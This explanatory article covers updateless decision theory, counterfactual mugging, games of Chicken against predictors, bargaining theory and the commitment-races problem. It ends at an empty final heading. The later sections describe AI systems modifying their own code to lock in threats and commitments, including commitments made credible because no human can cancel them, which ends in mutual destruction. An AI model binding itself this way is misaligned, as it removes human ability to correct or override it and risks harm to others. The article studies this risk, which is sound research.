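# Updateless decision-making and the risk of committing to policies from an immature prior

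## Choosing a policy in advance, and what makes a prior immature

In updateless decision-making, an agent uses its starting beliefs to work out how it should respond to everything it might observe, then sticks to that plan even when later information makes another action look better. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, and took its present form in 2009 and 2010. Much of its appeal comes from situations where others can predict what the agent will do. For example, blackmailers gain nothing by threatening someone they know will never pay. But an updateless agent also keeps acting on its starting beliefs after it has learned better, and it may have formed those beliefs early, on little evidence, without considering the possibility that turns out to matter.

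### Priors and policies

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account, so its beliefs on Monday are the prior for whatever it learns on Tuesday. When evidence arrives, the agent usually updates by discarding the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one.

Decision theorists use expected utility to compare options under such probabilities. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If every dollar counts as one unit of utility, a 50% chance of $10 has an expected utility of 5.

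A policy specifies what an agent does after each thing it might observe. A driver may find a mountain road open or closed, and can go on or turn back in either case. The driver therefore has four possible policies, one of which is "go on if it is open, turn back if it is closed". The driver can judge a policy ex ante, before finding out about the road, or ex post, afterwards. An updateful agent chooses each action when the time comes, based on its current beliefs. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best ex ante and then follows it.

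Updateless and updateful agents usually act the same way. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. If what happens after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the agent can maximize each term separately, which is what an updateful agent does once it has made the observation. Wei Dai, who devised the best-known updateless theory, gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, and an agent that updated after every draw would state the same probability. The two kinds of agent can choose differently only when the payoff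 after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case of that kind is Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. In a version with smaller stakes, an honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The game happens once, and the agent first hears of it after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks for the money.

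| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent that has seen heads gives tails a probability of zero. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless agent compares the two rows of the table, finds that paying is worth $450 more by its prior, and pays, although it knows that it will never see the $1,000. (In Nesov's original the prize is $10,000, which makes a promise to pay worth $4,950 in advance, and the sides of the coin are the other way round.)

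The two most common decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they are evidence for. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes both as dynamically inconsistent here, meaning that an agent following either theory would agree to the deal if offered it before the toss, but refuses once it knows the coin landed heads.

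The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, either. If it is right with probability q, paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars in advance and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 55%.

One reply under Nesov's post argues for paying by considering someone who learns that the coin landed tails and that the predictor withheld the prize because they would have refused to pay. That person would wish they were the kind of person who pays, which requires paying when asked. The opposing reply is that the person asked to pay after heads no longer faces a gamble. The coin has landed, there is no second round, and the $100 buys nothing. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to judge an action from the ex ante or the ex post standpoint. No neutral measure of performance would settle this, because each standpoint has its own measure.

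A complication raised in the discussion under the post matters more for what follows. Suppose there is a second predictor, who pays $1,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first. The agent will meet one or the other, and its prior gives the second predictor probability p. A policy of paying is then worth $450 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing $1,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, about 31%. Now suppose the agent meets the first predictor and knows which one it has met. An updateful agent ignores p at this point. An updateless agent still decides by p, so if its prior put p at 40%, it keeps its $100 even though it knows it did not meet the second predictor.

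### Where the idea comes from

According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov's post dates from 19 March 2009 and Dai's from 13 August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives a string of memories and sensory data and has to return an output. The algorithm has preferences about how certain other programs run, one of which may stand for the physical universe, and it returns the output whose consequences for those programs it likes best. It does not update as a separate step, and possibilities that the output cannot affect do not affect the comparison. Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later.

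This first version, which Dai later called UDT1, looked for the best output for the one input it had received. In 2010 Dai reported an apparent counterexample and a repair in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, cannot communicate, and win a prize only if they pick different letters, A or B. A copy that considers only the best response to label 1 finds no reason to prefer either letter. Copies that choose a whole rule, such as "A for label 1, B for label 2", win every time. The repaired version, UDT1.1, therefore chooses a whole rule before applying it to its input.

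McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put this in a formula. Let f be a mapping from inputs to outputs, that is, a policy. Let E be one possible way for the relevant programs to run, U(E) the agent's utility for it, and M(f, E) the probability that E happens if the agent implements f. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every E,

for each f, and keeps the mapping with the highest value. No input enters the calculation. Once an input arrives the agent only has to look up the answer.

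Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the general case for choosing this way in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their blackmail example, a researcher who can predict an AI system perfectly from its source code builds a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent reasons that losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy were to refuse, the researcher would not release it. Soares and Fallenstein call this method policy selection and credit the philosopher David Gauthier with an earlier form of it. They argue that it can only help, because an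 agent that selects among policies can always choose the policy "respond to whatever I have just observed as an updateful agent would."

That last argument is sound only if value is judged by the agent's own model of the situation. If the researcher would instead release the virus against a known refuser with probability r, the refuser expects to lose 150r million dollars, while an agent that always pays and always gets the demand loses $100 million. Refusing is then the better policy only if r is below two thirds. An agent that misjudges r can pick the worse policy, even though the method it used was supposed to do no harm.

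Updatelessness is a way of planning, and UDT is one theory that uses it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define updatelessness as calculating expected utility without conditioning on what one has observed. They use a puzzle called Transparent Newcomb to separate it from any view about causation. One glass box holds $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in another only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. An ordinary CDT agent takes both boxes because their contents can no longer change, but a CDT agent that does not condition on seeing the money takes only the million.

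UDT also has the agent reason as if it were choosing its algorithm's output wherever that algorithm runs, including inside copies of itself and inside a predictor's model of it. Soares and Fallenstein show that an updateless CDT agent still lacks this. It holds firm in the virus case, but it pays a blackmailer who got its original source code before it could change itself. For immature priors the difference hardly matters, because the trouble comes from choosing a policy in advance. An updateless CDT agent that starts from bad beliefs is stuck with them just as a UDT agent is.

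Dai has since grown much less sure of UDT. It looked like a clear advance at first because one idea seemed to solve several puzzles at once. Dai later came to think that it may not even be on the right track, and that it has mainly shown that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. Dai's list of open problems includes commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. It also includes the lack of any good way to be updateless about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle compute, such as a distant digit of pi.

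Another problem concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose nine agents in ten follow UDT and cooperate, one in ten follows CDT and defects, and nobody can tell which is which. The UDT agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8, so a CDT agent there has no reason to switch to UDT. Some in the field answer that this is only a small group exploiting a large one whose members look after each other, which would happen whatever theory they held. Others think that work since 2009 has confirmed the intuition behind UDT, but not any of its early formal versions. Most of the problems on the list remain open.

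### Bargaining

A bargaining problem consists of the agreements that two or more parties could reach, the utility of each agreement to each party, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose two parties can divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first takes x, the product is x × (100 − x), which is largest when each gets $50. If the first party has an outside offer of $20, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. A party with a better fallback therefore gets a larger share.

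The solution is one account of a reasonable split, but nothing forces the parties to adopt it. If one party can commit to demanding $80, and the other learns this before choosing, the other's best reply is to take the remaining $20. If both commit to demanding $80, both get nothing.

### Three ways a prior can be immature

A prior is immature when it is poorly calibrated, leaves out relevant possibilities, or rests on principles that the agent would reject on reflection. A bad outcome alone doesn't show that a prior is immature. An agent that hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging loses money and was unlucky, but it was right to give heads a probability of one half.

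Poor calibration is the most familiar of these faults. Suppose an agent is dividing $100 with a counterpart who will certainly agree to an even split. The agent can ask for half or commit to demanding $80, which has a higher expected value if the chance that the counterpart gives in is above 62.5%. The agent's prior puts that chance at 90%, so the demand looks worth $72. But only 30% of such counterparts actually give in, so the demand is worth $24.

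Suppose the agent then learns, before the talks begin, that this counterpart is one of the stubborn ones. An updateful agent would settle for $50. An updateless agent could respond to this too, since a policy can contain a clause such as "settle for half with anyone who holds out". But that clause is a mistake according to its prior, because counterparts who foresee it will all hold out, which lowers the agent's expected payoff from $72 to $50. So the best policy according to the prior omits the clause, and the agent presses its demand on someone it knows will refuse, leaving both with nothing.

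A prior can also lack a hypothesis altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, point out that agents with limited resources may fail to conceive of possibilities that bear on their decision, which is different from thinking them unlikely. For example, an agent might have thought about counterparts who give in and counterparts who hold out, but never considered that the other side might have handed the negotiation to a program that nobody can withdraw and that rejects any offer below $30. A demand for $80 will always fail against that program. Had the agent given this possibility even 1%, the right evidence could have raised it to 90% by ordinary updating, but updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that the prior leaves out.

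Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers who study degrees of belief have a well-developed account of learning from evidence, but no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change when a new possibility comes to mind. Macé and colleagues worry in particular that commitment races could push early AGIs (AI systems with general abilities comparable to a human's) into an updateless policy while there are still relevant possibilities they haven't thought of. In an example from the discussion under their post, Alice plans her dealings with a predictor before it occurs to her that the predictor might be "Crazy".

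The remaining fault is in the principles the agent used to set its probabilities. Suppose it follows the rule "list the hypotheses and give each the same probability". It lists three kinds of counterpart: those who give in at once, those who give in after a while, and those who insist on half. A demand for $90 then has a two-thirds chance of success and an expected value of $60, so the agent commits to it. If it had listed only counterparts who give in and counterparts who insist, the chance would be one half and the expected value $45, and the agent would have asked for $50 instead. The counterpart is the same in both cases, so the commitment depends on how finely the agent happened to divide its list. Most agents would drop the rule once they noticed this. Such a fault is hard to contain, because the same rule will have shaped many of the agent's other probabilities.

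### Many commitments at once

An ordinary commitment covers one situation. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you don't give the predictor the $100. You can sign the contract only if you have heard of the game beforehand, and you can read the terms first. A resolution to be updateless covers every situation that the prior allows for, including counterfactual mugging, even if the agent has never heard of it. If there are ten situations with two possible responses in each, the resolution selects one policy out of 1,024, and with twenty situations it selects one out of more than a million.

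An agent can select a policy without knowing which one it has selected. In McAllister's statement of UDT1.1, the best mapping follows from the agent's probabilities and utilities alone, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Someone who resolved to be perfectly updateless would be committing to demands, refusals and threats that nobody has worked out, and might well reject many of them if they considered each one separately.

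The policy an agent commits to also depends on when it commits. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a CDT agent would do if it could rewrite itself. They find that at any time t, it would choose to judge all its later decisions by the causal beliefs it holds at t. If it rewrote itself a year later instead, it would commit to a different set of responses. The quality of those responses depends on the quality of the agent's beliefs when it committed, and an agent that expects others to commit first has a reason to commit early.

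An agent can also take an intermediate position, such as being updateless about a coin toss and updateful about the character of its counterpart. It then has to decide, for each kind of information, whether learning from it is worth the loss of a firm stance. The agent can't safely put off this choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on all the facts, and a counterpart who can predict the agent could take advantage of that dependence just as before.

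## One agent facing a predictor in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each can swerve or dare (drive on), and each does best if the other swerves. If both dare, they crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Macé and colleagues study a version in which one driver can read the other's policy, so the other can credibly commit to daring by adopting a policy of doing so.

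### Why always daring works

Alice, a driver, faces a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly and chooses its best response. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, she gets less than 0. Her policy consists of a reply to a swerve and a reply to a dare, so she has four possible policies.

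| Alice's policy | Predictor's best response | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever it does ("always dare") | Swerve | 0 |
| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares ("yield") | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve whatever it does | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | Swerve | Less than 0 |

The predictor's choice depends only on how Alice would reply to a dare. If the predictor swerves, she should always dare, so only the first two policies need comparing.

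Once the predictor has dared, an updateful Alice swerves, because swerving gives her −1 and crashing gives her −10. A predictor that foresees this dares every time. An updateless Alice who commits to always daring gets 0, because the predictor swerves. The predictor moves before she does, but it bases its move on her policy.

### The crazy predictor

So far the predictor cares what Alice will do. Macé and colleagues call that type normal and add a "crazy" type, which dares whatever her policy is. Alice doesn't know which type she faces, and her prior gives the crazy one probability p. Her two serious policies are then worth:

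Always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

Yield: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

Alice should therefore yield when p is above 1/10 and always dare when it is below. The threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. If a crash meant a loss of 100, daring would make sense only once she was more than 99% sure that the predictor was normal.

The crazy type can be rational. Macé and colleagues accept that a driver who dares regardless may be rare, but think that bargaining has more plausible equivalents, such as a counterpart who has made a commitment based on a view of fairness that Alice hasn't considered. A predictor that bound itself to dare before it looked at her policy is also a crazy type, and if she has bound herself to dare too, they crash.

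Suppose p is 0.02, Alice has committed to always daring, and the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she now knows that this one is crazy. She also knows that she will lose 10 if she dares and 1 if she swerves, and that daring will deter nobody. Her policy is still to dare. Over 100 games with this p, on average, she does 1 better than an Alice who yields in each of the 98 where the predictor swerves and 9 worse in each of the other two, which leaves her 80 ahead. The crash, like the $100 payment in counterfactual mugging, is a loss that comes from following a policy that was good ex ante.

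### Predictors that make mistakes

A normal predictor can also misread Alice. If she always dares and it wrongly foresees that she will yield, it dares and they crash, exactly as if it had been crazy. Macé and colleagues therefore count a predictor that dares by mistake as a crazy one, which means that p has to cover both. Let c be the share of predictors that dare regardless and e the chance that one of the others misreads her. Then

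p = c + (1 − c) × e.

If c is 4%, always daring is the better policy only while e stays below 6.25%. Even with no stubborn predictors, the predictor has to be right more than 90% of the time for always daring to be better, whereas more than 55% was enough in the counterfactual mugging.

The 90% threshold is slightly too low if the predictor makes mistakes in both directions. A predictor that sometimes mistakes a yielding Alice for a daring one will sometimes swerve for her, which raises the value of yielding from −1 to −(1 − e). With no stubborn predictors, daring is then better only if e is below 1/11, about 9%.

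Economists have a more pessimistic result about imperfect reading. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even slight noise. A second mover who is already sure what the first will do dismisses any surprising observation as noise, so the first mover gains nothing by doing something else. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on assuming that players never randomize. Without that assumption, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), and when there is little noise, this equilibrium is close to the one in which the first mover keeps the advantage. An experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, varied the quality of the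 second mover's signal and found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. In Alice's game, small errors do little damage because the predictor trusts its reading of her. If it had made up its mind about her beforehand, it would ignore that reading, however accurate, and Alice would in effect be facing a crazy opponent.

### What an early probability can cost

The better policy now depends on p, which Macé and colleagues don't estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that Alice goes updateless early, when her prior puts p at 0.02. Always daring then has an expected payoff of −0.2 and yielding −1, so she commits to daring. Suppose also that careful thought about the predictors she is likely to meet would have put p at 0.4. By that better estimate, daring is worth −4 and yielding is still worth −1, so committing early leaves her 3 worse off in expectation.

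The opposite mistake does less damage. If Alice freezes p at 0.4 when careful thought would have led her to 0.02, she yields and gets −1 instead of the −0.2 she could expect from daring, a loss of 0.8. In this game, yielding when she should have dared loses her at most 1, while daring when she should have yielded can lose her up to 9.

By her own early estimate, Alice would gain little by thinking before she commits. An agent whose probabilities are consistent can't expect further thought to raise p on average. If Alice starts at 0.02, she can therefore give at most a 5% chance to ending up at 0.4, and that much only if p falls to zero in all other cases. In that case, thinking first would bring her −1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of −0.05. Committing at once brings −0.2, so she values the thinking at 0.15.

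The predictor may also move while she is still undecided, forcing her to yield and get −1. If she puts the chance of that above about 16%, committing at once looks better to her. By the better estimate, thinking first is worth 3, and the predictor moving first would not lower her payoff, because she would have yielded anyway. Her bad prior therefore leads her to the wrong policy and also makes checking it look pointless. If the crazy type has never occurred to Alice, she is even worse off, because she acts as if p were zero and sees nothing to check.

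### Losing by being known to learn

Suppose that 0.02 is correct. Alice's expected payoff is −0.2 if she always dares, but she gets −1 if she observes the predictor's move and responds sensibly. Responding leaves her 0.8 worse off because the predictor knows that she will do so.

This can happen only if the predictor can read her policy and changes its move because of what it reads. If it can't read her policy, or reads it perfectly but would make the same move regardless, her plans don't affect what it does, and swerving after a dare just raises her payoff by 9.

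Learning harms Alice only when a normal predictor can control the evidence she acts on. Suppose she studies how common crazy predictors are before the game, and her policy is to dare if the study puts p below 1/10 and to yield otherwise. A normal predictor can foresee her conclusion but can't change it, so it can't exploit her reliance on the study. It can exploit a policy of yielding to dares, because it can dare whenever it likes. Any other sign of craziness is safe for Alice to act on only if a normal predictor can't fake it. In principle, then, she can ignore the dare and still correct p, provided she has time for the study and the predictor didn't write it.

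Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran an experiment at the University of Copenhagen in which people could refuse to learn. Pairs of players divided 100 points over 15 rounds, with new partners drawn each time. Player A made a demand, then player B did, and if the two added up to more than 100 both got nothing. Before A's demand, B decided whether to see it. In one version A knew what B had decided, and in another A did not. B earned, on average:

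| | B sees A's demand | B refuses to see it |
|---|---|---|
| A knows B's decision | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| A does not know it | 33.7 | 21.4 |

When A knew that B would look, A demanded 63.3 points on average, leaving B to accept the remainder or wreck the deal. When A knew that B would not look, A demanded 49.6. If A couldn't tell, refusing to look brought B no concession and often led to incompatible demands. B players needed practice to see the advantage of not looking. In the version where A knew, fewer than 40% of them refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% did so toward the end. The players chose for themselves whether to look, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also had an obvious fallback in the even split, whereas Alice crashes if she ignores a dare.

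Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. If one player learns more and everyone else's information stays the same, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. This fits the lower row of the table and suggests that the bad result in the upper row comes from what A knows about B. Alice could therefore learn from a dare without loss if she could do so secretly, but she can't, because the predictor reads her policy.

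### Where stubborn bargainers come from

Economists call the crazy type a "commitment type." *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes it as a bargainer who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Even a small chance of meeting one matters, because flexible bargainers imitate the type to look tough and concede only later. Most reputational bargaining models simply assume that such types exist.

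Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, ask how stubborn players could survive. In their model, more successful ways of bargaining spread through a population, and rational players take a reduction in their payoff for being more sophisticated. However small this reduction is, the population can't be stable without some stubborn players. Intuitively, if everyone were rational and ended up with half, a player who mechanically demanded half would also get half, without the reduction. So a p of zero would be hard for Alice to defend, although the model gives no number that she could use.

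She also can't infer p from how well other negotiations go. The working-paper version of *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* reports stable outcomes that range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything being divided. Stubborn players are most common when bargaining wastes either almost nothing or almost everything. If Alice saw nearly all negotiations around her end quickly and well, she might conclude that p was low, and in that model she could be badly wrong.

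The result depends on rationality taking more resources than following a rule of thumb. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that having a separate rule for every new kind of interaction may take more resources than consistently maximizing one utility function, in which case evolution would favor the rational agents.

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models a contest close to Alice's. Some agents are obstinate and make the same demand of everyone, while others recognize the opponent's strategy and adapt. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and everyone ends up with an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, adaptive agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel,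 2004) shows that in the stable states for a pie of certain size, more than half the population obstinately demands exactly half and the rest adapt. In such a population, an agent who commits to demanding 80 out of 100 fails against more than half of all counterparts and earns less than 40 on average, while an agent who demands 50 always gets it.

Dawid and Dermietzel then simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds, with a 1% chance of a random change whenever an agent revised its strategy, and found that the equal split kept breaking down. Agents who insist on half and agents who adapt both earn half, so their proportions can drift. Once adapters make up more than five ninths of the population, an agent who insists on nine tenths earns more than half on average, because the adapters give way. Greedy demands then spread until they clash too often to be worthwhile. The share of counterparts who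 refuse to give way, and the amount they demand, therefore change over time. If Alice estimated p accurately during a quiet stretch and then froze it, she would still be acting on that number after the population had changed.

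## Two AIs that commit early to different ideas of a fair split

Alice's predictor only reacted to her policy. If the predictor can also adopt a policy in advance, each wants the other to do the reacting. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough, and that AI systems may be especially exposed to this pressure.

### Why each side hurries

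The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, even when a threat created them. It will therefore give in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse. For the same reason, it will make a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls such agents "bullies" and "cowards".

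When two agents that care only about consequences meet, the first to commit to a demand wins if the other finds out, because the other then does best by giving in. Reputation often limits this. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even an agent that cares only about consequences may resist. Reputation has less effect when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones.

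Choosing a good commitment takes time, because the agent has to work out what others might want, which demands they would accept and which punishments would backfire. While it thinks, it may learn that someone else has already committed, and then it will give way. Each agent therefore gains by committing sooner than is best for the group. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which both players would gain from letting the game continue, but each does better by ending it one step before the other. Going updateless is a particularly fast way to commit, since it settles every response at once.

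Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect more of this among AIs than among people. An AI can make a drastic commitment by changing its code, and it can more easily convince others that the commitment is real. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to live among powerful agents who would punish weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people have a reason to hand the decision to an AI, since a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it.

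A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that an agent with a real power to bind itself should use it very sparingly, because every commitment gives up future options. Kokotajlo agreed that agents will take this into account, but thought they would still commit too early.

### What "first" means

Alice's policy could shape a move made before her own because the order of learning is what counts. Kokotajlo describes each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about others and makes choices, deferring in each choice to the commitments it has learned about by then. An AI built in 2040 could therefore come before one built in 2030 in this order, if the older AI predicted the younger one's policy before settling its own.

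An agent can therefore lose the race by working out too much about its opponent, which gives it a reason to avoid some kinds of knowledge. A commenter suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on one's prior whatever the other driver does. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had noticed the same advantage in a bargainer whom messages can't reach, as long as the other side knows it, because news of a rival's commitment can't deter someone who never receives it.

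The two sides can't both be the first to commit. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), a reply to the philosopher Edward McClennen, discusses a rule that tells each player to choose as if the opponent will see the choice and respond to it. Two drivers who follow the rule in Chicken both drive straight and die. Gibbard traced the mistake to two readings of the sentence "if I do this, the other driver will expect it." A driver who trusts that both are rational may accept the sentence as an inference, because whatever they end up doing was presumably rational and the other driver will have foreseen it. But it doesn't follow that the other driver would have foreseen any other choice they might have made.

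Gibbard's parallel is a person who is always right at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which they can collect only by marking the correct total on a test. They know their answer will be correct, but they can't make the total $130 by marking $130. Alice could assume more than a correct prediction, because the predictor would have responded to any policy she picked. If two AIs each treat the other as that kind of predictor, they can't both be right.

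Letting the AIs read each other's code doesn't guarantee that they can avoid this conflict. Gibbard imagines two robots that can see each other's programs and play a jumping game. One wins if they land on the same foot, and the other wins if they land on different feet. If each could predict the other in time, both would win, which is impossible. So at least one must jump without having worked out what the other will do.

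### Two fair splits of ten units

Kokotajlo's main example has two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

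Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the clash arises. A and B have 10 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. B can use all 10, while A can use at most 5. Under the Nash solution each gets 5, because the product of their gains rises with A's share until A reaches its limit. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution A gets 3.33 and B gets 6.67, which is two thirds of the most each can use.

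A, who uses the Nash solution, could argue that they would take five each if it could use all ten, and that its limit rules out only splits they wouldn't have chosen anyway, so the limit shouldn't reduce its share. B could answer that an even split gives A everything it could ever want and B only half. A claims 5 and B claims 6.67, and each sees the other as the bully. Their claims exceed the ten units available by 1.67, so they reach no deal and both get nothing. Either of them would have been better off accepting the other's idea of a fair split.

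A may have known a great deal about B when it committed, including how many units B could use, but it had not considered that a reasonable counterpart might measure fairness differently. Macé and colleagues mention this gap specifically.

Bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt that A and B would have agreed if they had thought for longer. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two players who announce demands. If the demands clash, each player can stick to its demand or concede, with a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. When the penalty becomes extremely large, players who reject any outcome that both would rather renegotiate arrive at the Kalai solution, which is different from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Kalai solution keeps the two players' gains in a fixed ratio, which depends on how patient they are and how large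 a penalty each faces for conceding. With a ratio of 2 to 3, A would get 4 units and B would get 6.

Dutta contrasts this with models where the parties take turns making offers, which lead to the Nash solution. An AI that wanted to derive the right split would first have to decide what kind of negotiation it was in, and A and B could disagree about that too.

### Both commit at once

Alice's payoffs in Chicken (0 for winning, −1 for yielding, −10 for a crash) show how the race can end badly even if both sides do their sums correctly. Let both drivers be AIs that can commit to daring. Each expects that if it holds off, the other will commit and it will have to swerve, for −1. Each also thinks it 95% likely that the other has not yet committed and would swerve on learning that it was too late. Committing now then looks worth

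0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5,

which is better than −1. Both AIs commit and both get −10.

The 95% is faulty because each AI is guessing about an opponent that is doing the same calculation, whereas Alice's p described a population of predictors that didn't depend on her reasoning. Looking back at discussions from 2009, Dai found a remark that might help. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose may notice that when it decides to think less, its opponents are probably deciding the same. In this example, an AI would hold off if it saw more than a 10% chance of the other making the same move at the same moment. Dai was daunted, though, by the prospect that people might have to decide on such grounds how long to let an AI think before it commits.

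The same calculation works for the ten units. If A insists on 5 when it could have had 3.33, it gains 1.67 if B gives way and loses 3.33 if B has already committed. Insisting is worthwhile for A as long as it puts the chance that B has committed below one third. B has more to lose, so its limit is one quarter. If failure also meant a war in which each side lost 10 units, the limits would drop to about 11% for A and 10% for B. The threat of war makes a well-calibrated AI much more careful, but an AI that is 95% sure its opponent will give way commits anyway.

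Economists have studied this kind of failure for decades. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house says "$16,000, cross my heart," and the seller can only accept or lose the sale. He then had the two bargain by letter, with each offer binding once signed but unknown to the other until it arrives. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller signs for $19,000, there is no sale.

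The philosopher Derek Parfit described a deadlier version in 1984. Two people share an island, and one of them always carries out threats and has a bomb that could destroy it. The other, now that person's slave, escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes further threats pointless. Then the bomb's owner forgets about the change and threatens to set it off over a coconut. Both follow their policies, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one. An updateless agent would reject the second conclusion.

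Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalized Schelling's idea. Both parties make their demands before knowing how much they would lose by backing down, and each later learns only its own potential loss. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that talks can break down, and that when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

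Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) let each negotiator attempt a binding commitment at a small cost, then removed every strategy that a rational player would never use against another rational player. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain: one player takes everything, the other does, or conflict is highly likely. If attempts succeed with probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome ends in conflict with probability q², which is 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, such clashes may be unavoidable if the parties can try to commit only before the talks and can't be certain of success. Each side has a reason to try because the other's attempt might fail. A technology that makes commitments more reliable, as self-modifying code might, therefore makes conflict more likely when both sides have it.

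People seem to be more cautious than such models assume. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment in which players could commit in advance to rejecting low offers. Players used these commitments to get more, but less than theory predicts, and they were less aggressive than players who faced the same incentives but made the offer instead. The rules for reaching a deal also matter. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reports that when everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the gains, while under any majority rule no equilibrium does. A and B can't use majority rule to avoid this waste, because a deal between two parties needs both to agree.

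### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

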